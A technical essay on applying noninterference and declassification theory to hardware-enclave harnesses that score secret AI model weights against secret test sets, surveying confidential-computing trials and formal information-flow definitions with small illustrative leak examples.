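# Noninterference proofs for enclave programs that handle secret weights and test data

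## What runs in the enclave, and who must not learn what?

A noninterference proof shows mathematically that changing a program's secrets does not change anything an outsider can observe, apart from results that the owners of the secrets have agreed to release. Such a proof would be useful, for example, in testing AI models, where two organisations that do not trust each other may have to put their secrets into the same computer.

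The first secret is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Developers guard them closely because anyone who copies them has the model. The second is the test itself, because a model trained on the questions scores higher than it should. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. A tester who queries a model through the developer's ordinary interface sends the developer the questions in plain text, and can then rely only on a contract or a no-logging promise to protect them. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the weights, which few testers can obtain. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements serve the tester's side of this problem especially badly.

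Cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting them, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the slowdown at a factor of 100 to 10,000, too much for models with billions of parameters. The practical proposals therefore decrypt both secrets inside a hardware enclave, which neither party can look into.

### Sealed memory and signed code

An enclave is an environment inside a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The host is everything outside the enclave, including the machine's operating system, its hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) and whoever controls them. An enclave can be a single process, as in Intel SGX, or a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, as in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Isolating a whole virtual machine makes it easier to move existing software inside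 but leaves more software to trust.

The processor blocks the host's access to the enclave and disables debugging features such as breakpoints. It generates a new key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt whatever the enclave keeps in main memory, so a technician who reads the memory chips finds only ciphertext.

Isolation is of little use to a distant party who cannot tell what software the enclave contains. The remedy is attestation, a signed report from the hardware. While the enclave boots, each layer of software computes a cryptographic hash of the next layer before passing control to it, and these hashes make up the enclave's measurement. The processor signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. In the scheme of Trask and colleagues, a party then proceeds as follows:

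1. It sends the enclave a random number, which the report must contain, so that nobody can replay an old report.
2. It checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects for the agreed software.
3. If they match, it takes from the report a public key that the enclave generated at boot, and uses it to set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
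4. It sends its secret through that channel.

The second step works only if compiling the same source code always produces the same bits. Otherwise, a party can see that the enclave runs some fixed program but cannot tell which one.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which sit outside the main processor and so need their own protection. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode, with its own protected memory and attestation. Usually, a confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights and questions, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them across the connecting bus. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) found that this setup reduced throughput by 1 to 13 per cent with vLLM and by 3 to 66 per cent with SGLang, two widely used serving programs. That reduction is tolerable for an occasional test, at least with vLLM.

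### What the hardware leaves to the program

These protections keep outsiders from reading the enclave's memory, but they don't stop the program inside from writing a secret out. The program has to hold the weights and test questions in decrypted form to compute with them, and it needs a way to send out results. Its code determines what it sends. Attestation only identifies that code, so the signature is still valid if the code leaks the test questions by copying them into its output.

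*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the model developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), is the fullest design document for such systems. It assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave and that each party treats the others as attackers. It requires the program inside the enclave to use the weights and inputs only as needed to run the model, but the hardware does not enforce this requirement.

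A program can break it in several ways. It may have a bug, such as an error in parsing incoming data, that lets a crafted input take over the program or read its memory. It may include a malicious library, since an enclave image typically contains a language interpreter, numerical libraries and a base operating system, all written by outside developers. The tools that build the image can also be attacked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recall a 2016 demonstration in which an enclave's build tools arrived over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have altered them. Even a program that has no bugs or malicious code and outputs only the agreed result can leak secrets if its running time or pattern of memory accesses varies with them, because the host can observe both.

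At present the main defence is that people read the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source and reproduce the build. Developers and testers often want to hide parts of their code too, so Trask and colleagues let a party redact passages if an automatic check confirms that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which accesses the network. They reason that code made up only of calls that send nothing out cannot itself send anything out.

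A list that restricts which operations hidden code can run prevents the code from sending secrets out directly. But the code also returns values to the surrounding program, and one of those values may carry a secret into the final result. For example, an arithmetic function that never touches the network can still encode a test question in a number. Unlike the list, noninterference restricts what the output can depend on, which is what the parties care about.

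### Trials so far

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran an early test in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The test used the small public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The enclave combined AMD SEV-SNP with an H100 on Microsoft's cloud. Both sides approved and signed all the code before it ran. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of machine time. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The paper lists leaks through the timing of messages between GPUs as future work.

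Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype with a stricter limit on output. The developer and the auditor each upload encrypted material to an enclave, which runs the audit code against the model inside a sandbox. The enclave then publishes a single aggregated result, with a signed statement that ties it to hashes of the model, the audit code and the data. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model answered 51.4 per cent correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the expense came from the enclave's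 lack of a GPU, and newer hardware allows enclaves to use one.

However, the arrangement has a weakness for the developer, whose weights run under code that the auditor shows only to a regulator. A single aggregated result can carry little information, but the developer must trust that it is an honest score.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied the proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with unreleased prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The enclave was an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU on Google's cloud. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in their announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google cannot see the tester's prompts,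 and OpenMined makes the same claim in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The technical report supports a weaker claim. Trask and colleagues concede that Google's proprietary routines remained in the inference code, so nobody could inspect or allow-list all of it on the tester's behalf. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because these take private signing keys as inputs. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the set-up. Nothing suggests that any prompt leaked, but the assurance that none did rested partly on trust in Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud.

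IT Brief New Zealand reports that, outside these trials, Google and the benchmarking group MLCommons now offer enclaves for testing medical models on patient data, and NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. In the 2025 and 2026 designs, one party accepted code it could not fully read, and nobody in any of the three trials proved that the code did not leak the secrets.

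### The observers

Who must not learn what depends on who is looking. Four observers matter:

| Observer | What it can watch | What it must not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Encrypted memory and messages, their sizes, the program's timing and other outward behaviour | The weights, the questions and the answer key |
| Developer | Its own weights and whatever the enclave sends it | The questions and the answer key |
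| Tester | Its own questions and whatever the enclave sends it | The weights |
| Third party, such as a regulator or a reader of a public log | The published result | The weights, the questions and the answer key |

In the 2026 trial the developer was also the host, which is more dangerous than either role alone. A host that knows the weights can run the same model on its own questions, record how the machine behaves, and compare that record with what it saw during the real test. Timing that a host without the weights could not interpret may then identify a question. Anyone claiming secrecy has to specify which observers the claim covers and whether they may pool what they see.

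### A test with one released number

A simple case makes these demands concrete. A tester has 1,000 numbered questions, each with four possible answers. The secret test set, d, consists of the questions q₁ to q₁₀₀₀ and the correct answers k₁ to k₁₀₀₀. The developer has secret weights, w. Both send their secrets, encrypted, to an enclave that runs an agreed program, the harness. The harness loads the weights and passes each question in turn to the inference engine, the part of the code that runs the model: it splits the text into tokens, schedules the work, carries out the arithmetic and picks an answer. The harness compares that answer with the correct one and keeps a running total. At the end it releases one number:

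score(w, d) = the number of questions i, from 1 to 1,000, for which answer(w, qᵢ) = kᵢ

Any answer other than one of the four letters counts as wrong. The developer, the tester and any third party may learn the score. The host may learn it only if the parties publish it or the host is one of the recipients. Nobody may learn how the model answered any single question. These limits on disclosure are close to the single result of Schnabl and colleagues and much stricter than those in the 2026 trial, in which AVERI decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff judge them.

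Some facts are public from the start:

- the code of the harness and of the inference engine;
- the number of questions;
- the maximum length of a prompt, in tokens;
- the shape of the model, meaning the number of its layers and the sizes of its tables of weights.

Everything else about w and d is secret, including the length of each question. A harness can hide these lengths by padding every prompt to the maximum length, but the maximum itself is public because the host can infer it from the work the machine does. The model's shape is public for a similar reason, since it largely determines how much memory the enclave uses and how long each step takes, both of which the host can observe. Some developers will object to making the shape public. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the architecture among the things a model owner may want to protect, and the 2024 pilot could leave it visible only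 because GPT-2 was already public. A developer who wants to hide the shape has to disguise the memory use and running time too, for instance by padding the computation to the size of a larger model.

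## What does noninterference say?

The rules for the 1,000-question test state what each observer must not learn, but "learn" is too vague for a proof. Noninterference instead requires that a given observer see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in their secrets. The observer then cannot tell from what it sees which secrets the enclave held.

### The definition

Take one observer and one program. A starting state, s, contains all the program's inputs: the public facts, the weights w and the test set d. Write s₁ ~ s₂ if the observer cannot tell the two starting states apart from what it already knows, and write view(s) for everything it observes when the program runs from s. The program is noninterfering for that observer if:

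for all s₁ and s₂: if s₁ ~ s₂, then view(s₁) = view(s₂)

The developer knows w, so for the developer s₁ ~ s₂ means that the weights and public facts are the same and the test sets may differ. For the tester, it means that the test sets and public facts are the same and the weights may differ. When the developer also runs the host, as in the 2026 trial, the definition has to treat developer and host as one observer who knows w and sees everything the host sees. A program that satisfies the definition for the developer alone can still fail it for this combined observer.

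Chong, in *Language-Based Security*, allows the observer's view to be any function of a run's history, even the machine's power consumption, so whoever writes the definition decides which leaks count. For now, the view contains only the messages the program sends out. Memory addresses and timing can be added later. Chong also notes that the definition usually assumes the observer knows the code, which suits an enclave whose source code every party has read.

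*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the term *noninterference*. It models a computer as a machine that changes state as users issue commands and shows each user some output. A group of users G does not interfere with a group H if, for every sequence of commands, deleting G's commands leaves H's output unchanged. According to Purdue University's lecture slides, *Noninterference*, this model assumes that the machine holds no secrets at the start, that secrets enter only through commands, and that users learn only from outputs. The formula above compares two values of a secret, whereas Goguen and Meseguer compared a run with secret commands to a run without them. Chong traces the comparison of values to Cohen's 1976 work.

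Earlier definitions of security mostly described who could access which data. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objects that a system can fully obey such rules and still be obviously insecure. For example, a rule that lets the harness read both secrets does not restrict what the harness then does with them.

### Four fragments of a harness

Suppose that the observer is a third party who knows neither secret and sees only the variable `out`, after the program ends. The correct answer to question 1, k₁, is one of the letters A to D. The Copy fragment has one line:

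```
out := k₁
```

If one run starts with k₁ = A and another with k₁ = C, and everything else starts the same, the runs end with different values of `out`. One such pair is enough to violate the definition. This is an explicit flow, in which the program copies the secret, or a value computed from it, to a place the observer can see.

The Branch fragment never copies k₁ anywhere:

```
if k₁ = B then out := 1 else out := 0
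```

The observer still learns whether the answer is B, because k₁ decides which assignment runs. This is an implicit flow, which *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2016) describes as a leak through control, whereas an explicit flow is a leak through data. A reviewer who searches the code for places where secrets reach the output will find Copy but can easily miss Branch.

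The Loop fragment is harder to classify:

```
while k₁ = B do nothing
out := 1
```

Whenever Loop ends, `out` is 1. If k₁ is B, it never ends, and an observer who waits long enough will suspect this. Whether Loop violates noninterference depends on how the definition treats endless runs. Termination-insensitive noninterference compares only pairs in which both runs end, so Loop satisfies it. Termination-sensitive noninterference also requires that either both runs end or neither does, so Loop violates it.

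The Counter fragment uses both secrets throughout:

```
done := 0
for i = 1 to 1000
    r := answer(w, qᵢ)
    done := done + 1
out := done
```

The secrets determine every value of `r`, but `out` is 1,000 at the end of every run. Counter is safe as long as `answer` always returns. If some question could crash the inference engine, the crash would reveal something about the test, as the endless run does in Loop.

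| Fragment | What the observer can learn | Termination-insensitive version | Termination-sensitive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The value of k₁ | Fails | Fails |
| Branch | Whether k₁ is B | Fails | Fails |
| Loop | Whether k₁ is B, from whether the run ends | Passes | Fails |
| Counter | Nothing, if `answer` always returns | Passes | Passes |

A harness that releases the score violates both versions of noninterference, because the score depends on the secrets. The declared policy, the written statement of what each observer may learn, has to make an exception for the score.

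### How much an endless loop can leak

Researchers long tolerated programs like Loop on the ground that they leak at most one bit per run. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, show that this is wrong for programs that send messages as they go. Here is their counterexample, adapted to the test:

```
for each letter x in A, B, C, D
    send "still working"
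    if k₁ = x then loop forever
```

An observer can learn the answer by counting the messages, which are all identical. One message means A, two mean B, and so on. Askarov and colleagues report that three established checking tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accept programs of this form.

They also prove that a program that passes the termination-insensitive version can leak a secret no faster than by counting through the possible values in this way, which takes impractically long for a large secret. The full answer key is 2,000 bits, two for each of its 1,000 answers, and a million messages would reveal about 20 of those bits. The limit therefore protects a whole set of weights or a whole answer key fairly well, but it doesn't protect a single answer, which the program can leak in four messages.

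The termination-sensitive version closes this leak, but someone has to prove that secrets never decide whether a loop ends, or else forbid loops that depend on secrets. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues proved only the weaker, termination-insensitive version for a simplified computer, in a machine-checked proof (one whose every step a program has verified). Their machine halts when it detects a possible leak, and an observer might notice the halt. A test harness can probably meet the stricter version. The number of questions and the maximum prompt length are public, and the parties can fix a public maximum for the length of an answer, so every loop can have a public upper limit. Such a loop always ends, even if a secret makes it stop early, and the early stop matters only to an observer who can measure time.

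### Why no test of single runs is enough

Programmers mostly check claims about one run at a time, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file". Each run either obeys this rule or breaks it, and the program satisfies the rule if every run obeys it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call this a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. Access control is a trace property, and so is the rule from the double-blind trials that hidden code may call only functions on an approved list.

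Noninterference cannot be checked one run at a time, because a leak consists in how the output changes when the secret changes. Suppose the correct answer is C and the program outputs C. Copy produces this run, but so does a harmless program that always outputs C, so inspecting the run cannot show which program produced it. Noninterference is therefore a condition on a program's whole set of runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty.

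A single pair of runs with different views disproves noninterference, but testing pairs cannot realistically prove it. The answer key alone has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰²) possible values, and a program could leak for just one of them, so a proof has to cover all the pairs at once.

Self-composition is a way to do that with ordinary verification tools. It turns the claim about two runs of a program into a claim about one run of a program twice as long:

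1. Make a second copy of the program and rename every variable, so that x becomes x′ and the copies share nothing.
2. Assume that the public variables of the two copies start out equal, and assume nothing about the secrets.
3. Run the original and then the copy.
4. Prove that whatever the observer can see in the original equals its counterpart in the copy.

Branch becomes:

```
if k₁ = B then out := 1 else out := 0
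if k₁′ = B then out′ := 1 else out′ := 0
claim: out = out′
```

An automated solver quickly finds that the claim is false when k₁ = B and k₁′ = A, and the programmer can see from those two values exactly what leaks. For Counter, running the two copies in step makes the proof easier. The proof then shows that `done = done′` holds at the start and after every pass through the loop, whatever the model outputs, so it also holds at the end.

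Clarkson and Schneider credit Barthe and colleagues with this construction and generalise it. If some fixed number of partial runs, k, is always enough to expose a violation, the property is equivalent to an ordinary claim about k copies of the program. The theorem guarantees that this translation exists, but someone still has to find the facts needed for the proof, such as `done = done′`. When the copies run one after the other, the combined program never reaches the claim if the first copy never finishes, so this method establishes only termination-insensitive noninterference.

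### A host that interferes

The fragments so far run once, undisturbed. A real host carries every message in and out of the enclave. It can choose some of the inputs, delay or replay messages, stop the enclave and start it again. To cover this, let h be the host's strategy, a rule that picks its next action from everything it has seen so far. The definition becomes:

for every strategy h, and for all s₁ and s₂: if s₁ ~ s₂, then view(h, s₁) = view(h, s₂)

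There are endlessly many strategies, but a proof can proceed one action at a time. As long as the host has seen the same things in both runs, it will take the same next action in both. Rushby's version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer, the unwinding theorem, makes this precise. Decide which internal states of the program look alike to the host, and then prove three facts:

- If the host takes the same action in two states that look alike to it, it gets the same output.
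- If anyone takes the same action in two states that look alike to the host, the resulting states also look alike to it.
- If a party that must not influence the host takes an action, the states before and after look alike to the host.

By induction, the host's outputs then reveal nothing after any number of actions.

A definition of noninterference that covers only finished runs is not enough, because the host can stop the enclave before any run finishes. Askarov and colleagues point out that a program could send out its secret, loop forever and still satisfy such a definition. The views therefore have to agree at every point in a run.

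Replay turns small leaks into large ones. Suppose the program that sends "still working" lets the host choose which question number to use in place of 1. The host could restart the enclave 1,000 times, replay the tester's encrypted test set each time and collect the entire answer key. Askarov and colleagues' limit applies to a single run, so it would not prevent this. The proof therefore has to cover what the host sees across all restarts and include restarting and replaying among the host's possible actions.

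Attackers this strong are standard in the field. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, proves a form of noninterference for the small operating-system kernel of the same name. The proof assumes that all the software running on the kernel is malicious, was written with knowledge of the kernel's code and may execute any instructions. The theorem doesn't cover fine-grained timing.

The extended definition also assumes that the host can influence the program only through the actions on the list. If the host could change a variable in the enclave's memory, a proof about the program's code might not hold when the program runs. *Cerberus* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2022) supports this assumption for an abstract model of enclave hardware under a possibly malicious operating system. It proves that the measurement identifies the program correctly, that outsiders cannot alter how the program runs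 and that they cannot read its secrets. Such a proof ensures that the enclave runs the program as written, but the program itself could still leak secrets.

### Randomness

Language models often choose their words at random, with probabilities that the weights determine. Two runs with the same secrets can then give different outputs, and demanding equal views makes no sense. Probabilistic noninterference asks for equal probabilities instead:

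for all s₁ and s₂: if s₁ ~ s₂, then for every possible observation o, Pr[view(s₁) = o] = Pr[view(s₂) = o]

A program can leak a secret even if every output remains possible whatever the secret is. Chong gives an example in which a program draws a number from 0 to 999. If it draws 0, it outputs a random bit; otherwise, it outputs a secret bit. Seeing a 1 does not rule out either value of the secret, but if all the draws are equally likely, the output matches the secret 99.95 per cent of the time.

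One way to prove that the probabilities are equal is to give both runs the same random draws and show that their views agree. This brings back the ordinary two-run comparison, but it is sometimes too strict. Suppose a program encodes k₁ as a number from 0 to 3, adds a random number from 0 to 3, and outputs the remainder after dividing by 4. With the same draw, different values of k₁ give different outputs, but all four outputs are equally likely whatever k₁ is, so the program leaks nothing. The proof has to match each draw in one run with a different draw in the other.

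Graphics processors (GPUs) add unintended variation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU divides long sums among many threads, and if the order in which they finish affects the order of addition, the last digits of the result can vary from run to run. This usually does not matter, but when the model assigns two answers almost equal probability, it can change which answer is chosen and therefore the score.

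Treating this variation as harmless randomness is risky, because whoever writes the proof would need to know its probabilities and know that they do not depend on the secrets, and hardly anyone knows this about GPU scheduling. Chong describes a stricter alternative, observational determinism, under which everything the observer sees must follow from what the observer already knows. It permits no visible randomness, but it can be proved by self-composition. An inference engine must therefore fix the order of arithmetic wherever the result can reach an observer. The order can vary elsewhere, as in Counter, which outputs 1,000 however the GPU rounds.

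### Encryption, correctness and differential privacy

Memory encryption does not restrict what the program does with data after decrypting it, so Copy leaks just as much from encrypted memory as from ordinary memory. When the program sends encrypted messages through the host, different questions produce different ciphertexts, so a strict comparison of views would fail even if the encryption is sound. As Chong notes, some versions of noninterference therefore limit the observer's computing power, requiring only that no feasible computation can tell the two views apart. The host can still see the length of a message unless the program pads it.

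A program can be functionally correct, meaning that it computes what its specification asks for, and still leak secrets. For example, a harness could report the right score and hide the answer key in unused bytes of the same message, which would satisfy a specification that mentions only the score. Conversely, a harness that always reports a score of 500 is incorrect but leaks nothing. A program can also leak when its specification does not. Clarkson and Schneider describe a specification that allows a program to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a program that always outputs the secret bit meets the specification. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that seL4's code follows an abstract specification. Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for that specification, and avoided this problem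 by choosing a form of the property that carries over to any code that follows the specification.

Differential privacy limits how much a published statistic reveals about any one record. If test sets d and d′ differ in a single question, a differentially private program must satisfy, for every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[output from d is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from d′ is in S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. Changing one question changes the score by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the harness could meet this condition by adding random noise that averages about one question in size. If ε is 0, the probabilities must be equal, and changing the questions one after another extends the equality to any two test sets of the same size. The condition is then probabilistic noninterference, and the score is useless. In practice ε is above 0, so the output is allowed to depend a little on every question.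 Noninterference with an exception for the score allows the exact score out and forbids everything else. It does not limit what people can infer from the score, a problem Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside. A developer who submits many slightly different models could compare their scores and gradually infer parts of the test.

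## How can a policy let a score out and nothing more?

A harness that reports a genuine score fails strict noninterference, so its policy has to permit declassification, the deliberate release of information computed from secrets. The policy has to describe this exception precisely enough for a proof to rule out every other release. The simplest approach, exempting the line of code that sends the score, is not precise enough because earlier code could make that line send something else.

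### Exempting one function

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, make the exception a function of the secrets, f. Their condition, delimited release, adds one clause to the definition of noninterference:

for all s₁ and s₂: if s₁ ~ s₂ and f(s₁) = f(s₂), then view(s₁) = view(s₂)

If f gives the same value on two sets of secrets, everything the observer sees must be the same for both. Otherwise, what the observer sees may differ. With f = score, a strong model that gets 731 on a hard test must look exactly the same to the observer as a weak model that gets 731 on an easy one.

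The condition applies f to the secrets as they stood at the start of the run. This defeats a trick that Sabelfeld and Myers call laundering. In their example, a program may release the average of all employees' salaries. It copies one employee's salary over all the others and then releases the "average", which is now that employee's salary. The same trick works on the 1,000-question test:

```
for i = 2 to 1000
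    qᵢ := q₁
    kᵢ := k₁
out := score(w, d)
```

The last line computes the permitted function, yet `out` is 1,000 if the model answers question 1 correctly and 0 if it does not. Two test sets can both have a true score of 500 but differ in whether the model's answer to question 1 is correct. The views then differ although f has the same value for both, so the program violates delimited release. Sabelfeld and Myers also give compile-time rules that catch such programs by forbidding any change to a variable before a release that uses it.

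Delimited release permits a program to release the score but does not require it, so a harness that always reports a score of 500 satisfies the policy. Delimited release also treats every function on the policy's list as released. As Sabelfeld and Myers acknowledge, it therefore cannot express a policy that lets a program release either of two secrets but not both.

### A theorem for each observer

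The developer, the tester and the host start with different knowledge and receive different messages, so each needs its own theorem. The public facts are the same in both runs throughout:

- Developer: for all w, d₁ and d₂, if score(w, d₁) = score(w, d₂), then the developer's views are equal.
- Tester: for all d, w₁ and w₂, if score(w₁, d) = score(w₂, d), then the tester's views are equal.
- Third party: for all w₁, w₂, d₁ and d₂, if score(w₁, d₁) = score(w₂, d₂), then the third party's views are equal.
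- Host: for all w₁, w₂, d₁ and d₂, the host's views are equal, whatever the scores.

The host's theorem has no exception unless the parties publish the score, in which case the host gets the same exception as a third party. A developer who also runs the host counts as one observer, who sees everything visible to either role and is subject to the developer's condition. Each theorem must also hold for every strategy the host might follow.

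Suppose the harness finds a corrupted number in layer 12 of the weights and reports this to the developer. The message depends only on the weights, which the developer already knows, so the developer's theorem still holds. Sending the same message to the tester would make the tester's theorem false, because two models with the same score could produce different error messages.

Since the score depends on both secrets, both owners have to permit its release. *Decentralized Delimited Release* adapts the condition to parties who each set their own release policies and may add new ones while the program runs. A monitor enforces the policies during the run, but it also blocks some secure runs.

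### Encrypted messages

The host carries the encrypted score to its recipients, and a ciphertext that varies with the secrets breaks the host's theorem as it stands. Repairing the theorem by adding encrypt(key, message) to the list of permitted functions would permit far too much, as Sabelfeld and Sands show in *Declassification*. Delimited release depends only on whether a permitted function distinguishes two secrets, so permitting an invertible function also permits releasing its input. This is harmless for the score, because the number of correct answers reveals exactly as much as the number of wrong ones. But decryption inverts encryption, and the definition ignores how hard that is without the key, so the policy would let the harness send the plaintext.

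In *Cryptographically-Masked Flows*, Askarov, Hedin and Sabelfeld (2008) assume in their model that an attacker without the key learns nothing about a message from its ciphertext. Encryption randomly picks one of many possible ciphertexts for a message, so they compare all the outputs possible with one set of secrets to all those possible with another. Every output in one group must have a matching output in the other. The host may therefore see different ciphertexts as long as the differences reveal nothing about the secrets.

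Treating all ciphertexts as identical would go too far, as this fragment shows:

```
c := encrypt(key, "still working")
send c
if k₁ = B then send encrypt(key, "still working")
          else send c
```

If the second message differs from the first, k₁ is B. If the two are identical, k₁ is almost certainly not B, since a fresh encryption would very rarely produce the same ciphertext. A definition that ignored all differences between ciphertexts would miss this leak, a problem known as occlusion. Askarov, Hedin and Sabelfeld avoid it by matching ciphertexts more selectively. They never match ciphertexts of different sizes, so a harness that sends unpadded messages can still fail. They checked their proof with the Coq proof assistant. A result by Laud connects their condition to the standard cryptographic definition of security, under further assumptions about the encryption scheme. Their definition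 does not cover leaks through crashes.

The permission also depends on the key staying secret. A host can record the tester's encrypted questions and read them years later if the key is revealed. *Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) therefore treats releasing a key as itself a declassification. In their model, encrypting a value with a fresh key and then publishing the key amounts to publishing the value.

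### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by four dimensions. The test needs a rule for each:

| Dimension | Rule for the 1,000-question test |
|---|---|
| What information leaves | The score of the weights and test set that the parties supplied |
| Who controls the release | Neither the host nor one party alone, once both have approved the code and fixed their inputs |
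| Where in the code it leaves | The release gate, the one place through which declassified values leave the enclave |
| When it leaves | Once, after question 1,000 |

A policy that restricts one dimension of release can leave the others unrestricted. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log four digits of a customer's credit card number at each purchase. The policy limits what the shop reveals but not who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different digits each time and assemble the whole number.

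Delimited release restricts only what gets out. It accepts a harness that puts the score aside, passes a 0 through the gate, and later sends the real score in a debugging message. Only the score gets out, but it bypasses the gate, where the parties log and count releases. Gradual release rejects this harness. Askarov and Sabelfeld define an observer's knowledge as the set of secrets consistent with everything seen so far, and they allow that set to shrink only at marked releases. Here the 0 rules out no secrets, so the set shrinks at the debugging message, which is not a marked release.

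The same condition stops a developer from making the harness release only scores above 900. When such a harness ends without releasing a score, everyone can infer that the score was 900 or lower, and no marked release accounts for that knowledge. To meet the condition, the harness would first have to release whether the score was above 900.

Gradual release does not limit how much a program declassifies, so a harness that declassified the whole answer key would satisfy it. In *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM*, Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues (2026) prove gradual release for low-level code that their compiler then divides between an SGX enclave and the host. In their example, the enclave checks a one-time password and declassifies only whether it was correct, but the guarantee would still hold if the programmer declassified the password itself.

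The "who" dimension concerns parties that interfere with a release. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic require that attackers cannot affect what a program releases or whether it releases anything. An attacker who tampers with the inputs then learns no more than one who only watches. This rules out a harness that lets the host pick which question to score or lets the developer switch on per-question results.

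Strict robust declassification rules out every model evaluation, because the developer supplies the weights and the weights influence the score. Myers and colleagues add endorsement, an explicit step after which the program treats untrusted data as trusted, and a weaker property, qualified robustness, which lets endorsed data influence releases. The harness could endorse the weights after checking that they match a hash the developer published in advance. This prevents the developer from swapping the weights during the test, but the developer can still choose weights beforehand that extract information about the test.

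Endorsement creates another loophole. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates it with a sealed-bid auction. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but the system lets him construct his own by adding 1 to hers. The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. In the test, a developer could submit a model file that makes the loader fill one of the model's tables from the memory that holds the answer key. The model could then score 1,000 without the developer ever seeing the key.

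Cecchetti and colleagues block this with transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. The developer cannot read the answer key, so the harness may not endorse weights derived from it. Transparent endorsement and robust declassification together make up what they call nonmalleable information flow. This is harder to verify than ordinary noninterference because it compares four runs, covering two attacks on each of two sets of secrets. Self-composition would therefore need four copies of the program instead of two.

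### Fixing the function or guarding the gate

Two different policies could express "release the score and nothing else". A function policy names the score itself as the permitted function and defines answer(w, q) mathematically, as the answer that a model with weights w ought to give. A gate policy only describes what may pass the release gate. If gate(s) is the number that the code actually sends there, the policy has three conditions:

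- until the gate opens, the observer's view is the same whatever the secrets are;
- gate(s) is always a whole number from 0 to 1,000;
- if gate(s₁) = gate(s₂), then view(s₁) = view(s₂).

The function policy requires a proof to show much more. Suppose a bug in a numerical kernel occasionally makes the inference engine pick the wrong letter. Two pairs of weights and test sets might then have the same true score of 500, but the harness reports 500 for one and 499 for the other. That difference violates the policy, even though the leak is accidental. To rule it out, the proof has to show that the engine computes the right answers, or at least that its errors never make the output depend on anything except the true score. The parties could instead define answer(w, q) as whatever the engine returns. They would then not need to prove inference correct, but the engine's code, including any bugs,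 would define the score.

The same bug does not violate the gate policy, which accepts any number in the range, including 499 instead of 500, or a 0, 1, 2 or 3 that encodes k₁. Both policies allow the same maximum amount of information out per run, but only the function policy specifies which information. Under the gate policy, the parties need some other reason to believe that the number is the score, such as reading the harness and trying it on public questions.

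Murray, Tiwari, Ernst and Naumann (2023) describe a verification tool, Verdeca, in *Assume but Verify*. It first proves that the program reveals nothing except where the programmer has marked a value as public, then checks each marked release against a policy about the run's history. In their introductory example, a program may publish an average only once it has received at least six inputs. They machine-checked the underlying theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle.

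In the test, the history could record each answer the engine returned. The policy would then permit the release of one number after 1,000 questions, the count of recorded answers that match the key. A harness that encoded k₁ in the output would fail this check, but nobody would have to prove that the engine computes the model correctly. The engine could still choose its answers to leak information, but only through the total. This compromise suits cases like the 2026 trial, where Google kept part of the inference code hidden, provided that the hidden code is confined to returning answers.

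### Attacks that obey the policy

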